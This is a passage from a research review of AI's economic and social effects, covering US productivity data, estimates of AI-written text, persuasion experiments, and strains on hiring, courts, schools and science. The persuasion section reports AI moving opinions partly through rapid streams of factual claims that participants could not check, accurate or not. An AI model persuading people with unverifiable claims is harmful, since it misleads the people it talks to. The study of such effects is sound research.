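Measures that avoid these problems have others. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, which METR suspects is because they had in mind its earlier findings about misjudged speed.

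METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analyzes 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken a skilled engineer without AI, and the researcher compared that with the time actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound and thinks the real multiplier is substantially lower. One likely reason is that people give an agent jobs they would not have bothered to do by hand. If a job is worth only ten minutes of someone's time, counting the two hours it would have taken without AI overstates its value.

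### From more code to more software

Even when AI saves programmers time, they may not produce more finished software. Code must pass automated tests and review by other programmers before a company releases it, and customers must then find it useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that programmers at one firm had doubled their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before accepting, and that review had become the constraint.

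A simple calculation shows how a large gain can shrink this much. Suppose that coding takes a share s of the work needed for a release, AI makes it k times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The time per release, relative to the old time, is

T = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

An increase of 180% means k = 2.8, and 30% more releases with the same staff means T = 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77. Solving for s gives about 0.36, so both figures would fit if coding had been a little over a third of the work. Even instant coding would then increase releases by no more than 56%. The true share may well differ, since 180% is the top of the range that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found, and AI may also speed up some reviewing.

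The remaining steps can also get slower as code piles up. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, an article from a technology publisher, the share of software builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low, and less of the growing volume of code reaches users. The article also describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for work outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally in generating ideas, but people whose skills were far from the task did 13% worse than specialists at carrying them out.

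For this reason, counts of code are weak evidence of economic output even when they rise quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced changes that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Even if these estimates are right, they measure how hard the code would have been to write, which is no longer a good guide to its value once AI has made it easy to write.

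### From time saved to the whole economy

Most working hours are spent on tasks that AI does not speed up, and many people do not use AI at work. Suppose that AI saves 25% of the time on tasks that fill 20% of working hours, and that 40% of workers use it for those tasks. Each user saves 5% of their hours (0.25 × 0.20), which is a saving of 2% of hours across the economy (0.05 × 0.40). The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

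| Time saved on the affected tasks | Share of hours those tasks fill | Share of workers using AI | Total hours saved | Resulting rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 19% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 20% | 40% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 16% | 19% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 25% |

The 19% in the first row is the share of employees who told Gallup in June 2025 that they used AI at least a few times a week, as reported in Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*. The 40% in the second row is close to the share of Americans who were using generative AI for any purpose when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote. Use has varied even more between countries. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

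These results are upper limits if every hour of work is equally valuable. They assume that people turn all the time they save into extra output, but people may spend it checking AI's mistakes, doing tasks of little value or taking longer breaks. In Denmark, for example, the time that chatbot users saved had no clear effect on their earnings. Firms that reorganise around AI may also see their measured productivity dip at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The gain could exceed these limits if AI's users are better paid than average, so economists usually weight tasks by their share of costs, following a formula by Charles Hulten.

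The results are also one-time increases in the level of productivity. A 2% gain spread over four years would add about half a percentage point a year to growth and then stop. Even in the last row, where AI does its share of the work instantly for everyone, the economy gains 25% once, less than a single year of explosive growth. To cause growth on that scale, AI would have to keep expanding the share of work it can do or speed up the discovery of new technology, and trials on existing tasks measure neither.

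### US productivity up to the third quarter of 2026

The main official measure of US labour productivity is output per hour worked in businesses outside farming. It rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives more detail from the same release, published on 5 November, and *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, gives the year's changes in output and hours separately. The single-quarter rates in the table are annualised, meaning they show how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace.

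| Period | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019, per year | 1.5% | – | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 to third quarter of 2026, per year | 2.2% | – | – |
| Third quarter of 2025, annualised, as first published | 4.9% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualised, before the November revision | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised, preliminary | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
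| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The Productivity Institute reported growth of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. In September 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, and two months later the Bureau raised that to 2.1%. The preliminary third-quarter figure of 3.6% is probably too low as well, because the Commerce Department later raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

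Over longer periods, productivity growth shows a real but modest acceleration, from 1.5% a year before the pandemic to 2.2% since. Revised annual figures in Parkiet put growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, which left productivity about 2.5% higher than if it had grown at the 2007–2019 rate over those two years. In the worked example above, AI could raise productivity by at most 2% if 40% of workers used it, and by at most 1% at the rate of use Gallup found in mid-2025. AI could therefore explain a meaningful part of the acceleration but is unlikely to explain all of it, and the example's other assumptions are only illustrative.

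### Whether AI explains the acceleration

The strongest argument that AI is raising productivity growth is that growth has been fastest in the industries that use AI most. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian of information, professional services and finance, which he identifies as the heaviest users of AI. Their trend productivity growth has risen from 2.2% a year to 5.0% since 2022. Basmajian adds that AI seems to have affected only about 15% of jobs so far. If these are the jobs in the three industries, the 2.8 extra points of growth would add about 0.4 points to the national rate (2.8 × 0.15), and more if the industries were weighted by output. That would be a large part of the 0.7-point national acceleration, although the two comparisons cover different periods. By contrast, manufacturing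 productivity grew by only 0.3% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, according to The Productivity Institute.

The industry comparison shows where the acceleration happened but is weaker evidence of why. A trend starting in 2022 begins at the end of the pandemic hiring boom, when many technology firms had more staff than they needed. Goldman Sachs also found that the pickup came mainly from technology and related industries such as research, engineering and consulting, but concluded that it was "probably premature to ascribe all of the acceleration to AI", as Mint reported in October 2025. These industries had also spent years investing in cloud computing, data analysis and earlier forms of machine learning.

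The timing is harder to reconcile with AI as the main cause. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. ChatGPT had come out only weeks before the acceleration began, so very few people could have been using it for work. Two years later, METR still found that AI slowed down experienced programmers. Something else must have started the acceleration, though AI may have sustained it since.

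Spending on AI can also raise productivity statistics. Building data centres and power plants counts as output, whether or not the AI that runs on them makes anybody more productive. In January 2026, The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* said that an AI spending boom had probably fuelled the rapid growth of late 2025. This is a real effect of AI on the economy, but a construction boom can end, and it is little evidence of what AI does for the people who use it.

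### Fewer workers or more output

Output per hour grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus that of hours, so employers can raise it by cutting hours as well as by producing more. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output grew by 2.3% and hours by 0.2%. Wilkins cites a *Financial Times* warning that lower headcount may explain the productivity gains in industries that use AI heavily. Employment in financial activities, for example, has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*.

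The slow growth in hours may have several causes other than the use of AI. Economists cited by The Business Times say US trade and immigration policy has reduced both the demand for workers and the supply. Employers also hesitated to hire while they worked out how many people they would need after investing in AI, which reflects expectations about AI more than its use. The US economy added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024.

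When output grows while hours stay flat, workers are producing more per hour, but that gain is hard to project forward. A firm that dismisses underused staff raises its productivity once. A firm that stops hiring juniors also raises its productivity, even if nobody works faster, because the remaining workers are more experienced on average. Firms may be doing this in the occupations most exposed to AI, though the missing young workers are too few to change national productivity much.

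Johnston and Makridis find that exposure to AI went with higher employment up to 2024. If they are right, shrinking workforces cannot explain the early productivity gains in exposed industries. But more recently, Wilkins described what appears to be an internal Goldman Sachs report that links exposure to rising unemployment in professional industries outside technology, such as finance and telecommunications. The relationship may have changed after 2024, or the results may differ because the two analyses measure exposure and employment differently.

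Data revisions have raised measured productivity growth. When employment stalled in the summer of 2025 while output kept growing, Mint suggested that the gap might be a data error that later revisions would close. Instead, in March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. This raised measured productivity and, together with growth in the following quarter, lifted average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. A good part of the recent improvement in the figures therefore comes from the lower count of hours. Output grew 2.3% over the latest year, which is well within the normal range for the US economy.

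## AI's effects on writing and persuasion

AI has changed written language faster than it has changed employment or output. By the newest estimate, AI had helped write at least part of about nine in ten new biomedical papers by December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. In trials, AI has persuaded people more effectively than human experts have, but researchers know much less about how often it persuades people outside trials.

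### How researchers estimate the share of AI text

People who try to spot AI text usually do little better than guessing, so researchers look for statistical traces across thousands of documents. Large language models (LLMs) overuse certain words, and a sudden rise in those words after 2022 gives a rough measure of how many writers are using AI.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked 379 such words, including "delves" and "potential", in 1.2 million papers. For each word they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to estimate how often people would have used it without AI. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. AI must therefore have helped with at least 17% of abstracts. The true share is higher, because some of the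 abstracts that AI worked on would have contained "these" anyway. To allow for this, Holzwarth and colleagues treat the collection as a mixture of human and AI-assisted texts:

q = (1 − β)·h + β·a

Here q is the share of all documents that contain the word, h is the share among human texts, a is the share among AI-assisted texts, and β is the proportion of documents that had AI help. Solving for β gives (q − h) ÷ (a − h). Nobody can observe a, but it cannot exceed 1, so with q = 0.50 and h = 0.33, β is at least (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for groups of words so common in AI-assisted text that almost every such document contains at least one, which brings a close to 1 and the minimum close to the true β. In a simulation, the method came within two percentage points of the true proportion.

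The method depends on human vocabulary staying on its old trend. The estimate is too high if people pick up the words AI uses unusually often, and too low if they avoid them. The method also counts a paper with one AI-edited paragraph the same as a paper written entirely by AI.

Other researchers estimate the share of AI text directly by having language models write sample texts, then finding the mixture of human and AI text that best fits the real collection. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied this approach to complaints, job postings and press releases. But the estimates depend on the sample texts. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 35% and 18% because they used different prompts and models. The approach also misses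 AI text that a person has heavily edited, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*.

A detector, by contrast, is software that labels each text separately. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applies one to 186,000 articles. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained their own on parliamentary documents. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, and the error rates vary with language, length and type of website. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, corrected for both kinds of error, partly by checking how often their detectors flagged pages from before 2022. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With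 AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis, reported the flagged share without correcting for these errors.

### How much text AI helps to write

| Kind of text | Share with AI writing | Date | What the share counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 89% | December 2025 | Papers with AI help in any main section | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | 68% | December 2025 | Abstracts with AI help | Holzwarth and colleagues |
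| US newspaper articles | 9% | Summer 2025 | Articles partly or fully by AI | *AI use in American newspapers* |
| Press releases on Newswire | 24% | September 2024 | Text that AI wrote or changed | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | 14% | Third quarter of 2024 | Text that AI wrote or changed | Liang and colleagues |
| UK written parliamentary statements | 15% | January to April 2026 | Statements with at least one AI paragraph | Suvanto and colleagues |
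| Swedish parliamentary motions | 9% | September 2025 to April 2026 | Motions with at least one AI paragraph | Suvanto and colleagues |
| Web pages, all languages | 24% | August 2026 | Pages that AI wrote or edited | Visokay and colleagues |
| Web pages, English | 10% | July 2026 | Pages with significant signs of AI | Bestvater and colleagues |

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 52% of biomedical papers published in 2024 contained LLM-assisted text, far more than earlier estimates for scientific papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) put the share at around 10% of papers published that year. Much of the difference comes from method, since many earlier studies reported only the excess use of particular words, which gives a minimum. Surveys support the higher figure. In one from mid-2025, more than 70% of the researchers who responded said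 they used AI for help with writing. Much of this help is probably with English, since the estimated share of LLM-assisted papers in 2025 was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere.

The corporate figures are two years old. Liang and colleagues found that growth had slowed sharply by the end of 2023, and suggested that either most willing users had already adopted AI or newer models had become harder to detect. The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024* reports a count by the financial magazine Barron's, which found that use of "It's not just a ___, it's a ___" in US company documents and analyst calls had doubled twice since 2024. One phrase is a crude measure, but its continued spread suggests that AI use had not reached saturation.

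In the UK Parliament, the share of statements with at least one paragraph flagged as AI-written nearly doubled between 2025 and early 2026. About two points of the 15% are probably errors, because the detector also flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021. Suvanto and colleagues searched all the texts for disclosure of AI use and found none.

The two web estimates appear to conflict, since Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for English-only pages, more than three times the Pew figure. Both teams sampled Common Crawl, a public web archive, and used the same detector, although Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English. If missed AI text explained the whole gap, the shared detector would have to catch only about three in ten AI pages. The teams probably also used different thresholds, because the detector grades the degree of AI involvement, and a page with light AI editing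 may count in one study but not the other.

Another apparent conflict is about growth. Graphite, a search marketing company, found that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles, with a peak in November 2024 and a slightly lower figure in early 2026, according to UTS (2026). But Visokay and colleagues found that growth across the whole web had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023–24 to 8.1 since January 2025. Graphite measures new text, while Visokay and colleagues measure everything online, so a simple model helps to compare them. If p is AI's share of all pages, a is its share of new pages and r is the fraction of pages replaced each year, then

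change in p per year = r·(a − p)

If AI's share of new pages (a) and the rate at which sites replace or rewrite pages (r) stay constant, growth in AI's share of all pages (p) slows as p approaches a. Faster growth therefore means that a is still rising, that r is rising, or that Graphite's articles are not typical of the web.

AI pages are concentrated on sites that few others link to. Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites account for about four fifths of the increase since December 2021. AI text appears on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6% in the best connected, which includes platforms such as WordPress and Vimeo. AI's share of the text people read is therefore probably below 24%, although links are only a rough guide to readership.

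### Whether people write and think more alike

The clearest evidence that AI makes writing more uniform comes from the laboratory. *PersonaMail* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without an early OpenAI model. Those who used the model drew on a narrower range of words and ideas, and their essays were more alike.

Writing on the web has also changed. Bestvater and colleagues compared web pages published after ChatGPT's release and found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since early 2023 and Oxford commas 63% more frequent. Words typical of AI more than doubled in frequency, but nearly all of that rise came by early 2024, and they have since stayed at about 26 per 10,000 words, while em dashes have kept increasing. AI's writing habits evidently change, so researchers who count a fixed list of words may gradually miss more AI-written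 text.

Biomedical authors in countries where English is not the main language once used far fewer of the 379 marker words than authors in English-speaking countries, but by 2025 they used them almost as often. Holzwarth and colleagues call this linguistic convergence, though some of it means that more people can now write fluent academic English. The effect on content is less clear. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which covers 69,209 health informatics articles, reports that AI-assisted papers were less varied in topic and meaning but drew on a wider range of earlier research. Researchers who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the comparison cannot show that AI narrowed the topics.

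None of these text measures can distinguish people who have changed how they write from people who let AI write for them. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) argues for studying unscripted podcasts instead, because even a spoken lecture may follow an AI script. Direct evidence about conversations with AI is reassuring. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that people adapted to the model's style about as much as they would to another person's, while the model adapted far more to theirs.

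Ordinary adaptation could still make people more alike if millions of them adapt to the same partner. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models this process mathematically. In its model, it matters whether everyone shares one language model or has a personalised one, and whether the language model keeps learning from text it has influenced. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, argues that such a loop will narrow how people reason as well as how they write. This is plausible, but most of the evidence concerns wording and topics. The essay experiment measured the ideas people wrote down, which may differ from what they went on to believe.

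### Trials of AI persuasion

Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. The strongest evidence that this has changed is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, which was an AI model, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human. Afterwards, they rated their agreement again.

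| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

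Prizes of up to £1,000 gave all but the first group a reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. AI's lead over the debaters, estimated separately for each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups the number of such claims correlated strongly with how far opinions moved. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive.

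This explanation also points to a weakness in the study's design. Participants could not paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Both rules kept AI text out of the human conversations, but they also slowed the human persuaders, and speed seems to have decided the contest. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with the non-political conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

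Most of the effect did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to too little to detect. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

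### What is known about real elections

None of these experiments measured votes, and there is much less evidence from election campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* paper by Lin and others in which conversations with AI shifted voters' stated preferences. They also cite reports that campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and a study of Portugal's 2025 elections that examined how people on the social network X used the chatbot Grok in political discussions. This evidence shows that AI is being used in campaigns, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many votes AI has changed.

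Past research on political advertising gives reason to expect small effects. A set of 59 randomised experiments, published in 2020, found that advertisements had little influence whatever their content or context. AI conversations move opinions more, but a campaign must first get people to take part. If 1% of voters had a conversation like those in the experiments and shifted by 12.9 points, the average opinion across all voters would move by 0.13 points, or by 0.02 points once the shift among participants had faded to 1.9. Reaching half the electorate would make both averages fifty times larger. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that for mass persuasion the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each message is. Their paid volunteers gave 14 minutes of attention, which would be hard to get from ordinary voters.

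### Fast use, uncertain reach

AI writing spread within two or three years. The estimated share of biomedical papers written with AI help rose from 19% in 2023 to 77% in 2025, while the effect on jobs remained small and disputed. One likely reason is that a person can start using AI to write without anyone else's agreement, whereas jobs change only when employers reorganise work. Rapid use is therefore weak evidence that economic effects will follow at the same speed. Forecasters also can't treat the persuasion trials as a measure of social influence, since the trials measure AI's effect on people who have agreed to talk to it.

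The share of biomedical papers written with some AI help has little room left to grow because it cannot exceed 100%, but AI could still write more of each paper. In samples of equal length, AI had helped with 68% of passages from discussion sections and only 32% of passages from methods sections. In areas where the share is lower, a pause in growth is poor evidence that it has reached its limit, as Modis's forecast for internet use showed.

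Persuasion per conversation may also be approaching a limit. In the experiments, raising the number of claims from 12 to 37 added about four points. The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so another four points would take about 114 claims, probably more than most people could absorb in 15 minutes. Better arguments might still increase persuasion.

The reach of AI persuasion, by contrast, could grow abruptly. AI systems can already persuade people, and their effect is limited by access to people and their attention. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the companies behind those systems decide which positions their models will argue for. If one of those companies changed its policy, or a large messaging service allowed AI campaigners, millions of people could be exposed to AI persuasion within days. Writing style could shift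 just as suddenly, because an update to one widely used model changes the drafts of everyone who relies on it.

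## AI's effects on courts, schools, science and government

Institutions often judge people by the documents they submit. An employer reads a cover letter as a sign of ability, a teacher reads an essay as proof of learning, and a journal editor assumes that a polished paper took work. AI has made such documents easy to produce, so each one is weaker evidence about its author, and institutions have more of them to read. The best evidence of the first effect comes from hiring, and of the second from US courts.

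The first problem follows from a 1973 theory by the economist Michael Spence, which *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies to AI. In this theory, a document is a credible signal of ability if able people can produce it with less effort than others. Suppose an interview is worth £50 to any applicant, and a letter tailored to the job takes £30 worth of effort from a strong applicant and £70 worth from a weak one. Only strong applicants will write such letters, so the employer can identify them. If AI cuts the effort to £1 worth for everybody, weak applicants will write them too, and the employer will learn nothing from the letters.

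### Job applications

Galdin and Silbert studied written proposals on Freelancer.com, where employers post short coding jobs and workers reply with a proposal and a price. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether workers would finish. Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated it without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

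In the simulation, employers have to rely on visible facts such as a worker's reputation on the site, which explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. In April 2023, the real site gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that writes proposals for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million bids from before and after the change in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Within a month, the correlation between how well a proposal was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied had dropped, and it fell by 52% overall. The correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%. Real employers did turn to reputation, as in the simulation, but hiring, wages and the number of completed jobs did not change detectably.

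The correlation halved but did not vanish, so the proposals may have kept some of their value, which would make the two results compatible. Completed jobs are also a crude measure of quality, and the data end five months after the button appeared. The totals don't capture how the employers' adjustment disadvantages newcomers, who have no reputation to show.

AI makes it harder to pick good candidates in some cases but not others. In experiments with employers and start-up investors, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*) found that giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4–9% less accurate overall but more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weak applicants' cover letters the most, but mainly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters, so these applicants did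 not get more interviews.

Job applications have also increased. UK graduate employers received an average of 140 per vacancy in 2025, the most in three decades, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Is Changing What Employers Look For In Job Candidates* (2026). Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to the recruiting firm Ashby's figures in Ya Libnan's *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn’t* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. AI is only one cause. One-click application forms also make applying easier, and more people compete for each opening when firms hire less.

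Many employers have changed their hiring procedures in response. TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* reports a 2026 survey of 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland by Greenhouse, a hiring software company. Of the employers surveyed, 90% had changed their process because of fake or AI-written applications, and about half of those had added a human interview. Greenhouse promotes AI interviews as the remedy, so it benefits when employers distrust written applications. The Business Times' *Picture-perfect AI resumes push firms back to tests, referrals* similarly reports that London recruiters are returning to timed tests and personal recommendations. Tests may be fairer than cover letters, but recommendations favour people who already know someone at the firm.

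### Courts

The best-known effect of AI on courts is the invented citation. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

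The number of new cases may already have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better AI models and tools, and he does not consider the problem a major one. A few months earlier, the same database seemed to show cases still rising. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the US had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025, and repeats a projection of 1,200 to 1,300 for the full year.

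The decline is still uncertain. Charlotin's counts for recent quarters may rise as he finds more decisions, and they include only errors that a court noticed. In the analysis that Legal Reader describes, about a quarter of the errors were misdescriptions of real cases, which are harder to catch than invented cases. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 suspected or confirmed cases in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) and 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), published eight weeks later.

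Existing powers let judges punish filers for citing invented authorities from the start, but judges have used them inconsistently. Legal Reader describes penalties for similar errors that ranged from a warning to suspension, with recorded fines totalling more than $1.15 million. Specific rules took longer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule, issued three years after *Mata*, that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Filers cannot leave this check to specialised legal research tools, which invent material 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article the library cites.

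More people are also suing without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*) found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, about 11% of US federal civil cases from 2005 to 2022 had a self-represented party, compared with 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, and there was almost no increase in patent and securities fraud cases. Among sampled complaints, including those written by lawyers, the share containing AI text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

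Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that other causes could explain the increase. Filings began to rise in 2021, household debt was growing, and in 2025 the federal government cut back its own consumer and civil rights enforcement. The response also notes that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT. The enforcement argument is a good one, because people may sue when the government no longer does it for them. The debt argument is weaker, because people who fall behind on debts mostly end up in court as defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell.

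Figures in *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) allow a rough estimate of how much AI has contributed to the increase in self-represented lawsuits. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later cases. But only 13.9% of complaints show signs of AI drafting, and that figure covers two fast-growing categories and excludes complaints on standard forms. If the share were the same across all self-represented cases, detectable AI drafting could explain at most two fifths of the increase. The rest would have to come from AI use that leaves no trace, such as asking a chatbot whether one has a case, or from other causes.

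Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more authorities than other complaints, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

### Scientific publishing, schools and public agencies

Scientific reviewers are usually unpaid, and AI can write both the papers and the reviews. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received about 7,300 papers for its 2024 meeting and more than 19,000 for 2026, though the field was also growing fast. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI had substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at four such conferences in 2023 and 2024. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that a detection company had classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting as entirely AI-written. By then, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, ICLR had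 told authors and reviewers to disclose any use of AI, but this rule does little to stop reviewers who are willing to hide it.

Schools have a harder problem, because the purpose of an essay is for the student to learn by writing it. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to online exams at a British university. Markers failed to flag 94% of these answers and graded them, on average, half a grade boundary above those of real students. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Ordinary access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, but when those students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than students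 who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, so the effect depends on how schools use AI. Some have chosen bans. Hicks reports that Berkeley's law school now bars AI from most coursework, while 96% of law students in summer jobs said in a 2026 survey that they used it at work.

Public agencies can sometimes control excess submissions with a simple limit. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health announced that from September it would accept at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit works because applicants are identified by name and employer. Public consultations often lack such checks, and they were receiving fake submissions before ChatGPT. In 2021, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017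 proposal to repeal US net neutrality rules were fake.

### Whether institutions fail suddenly

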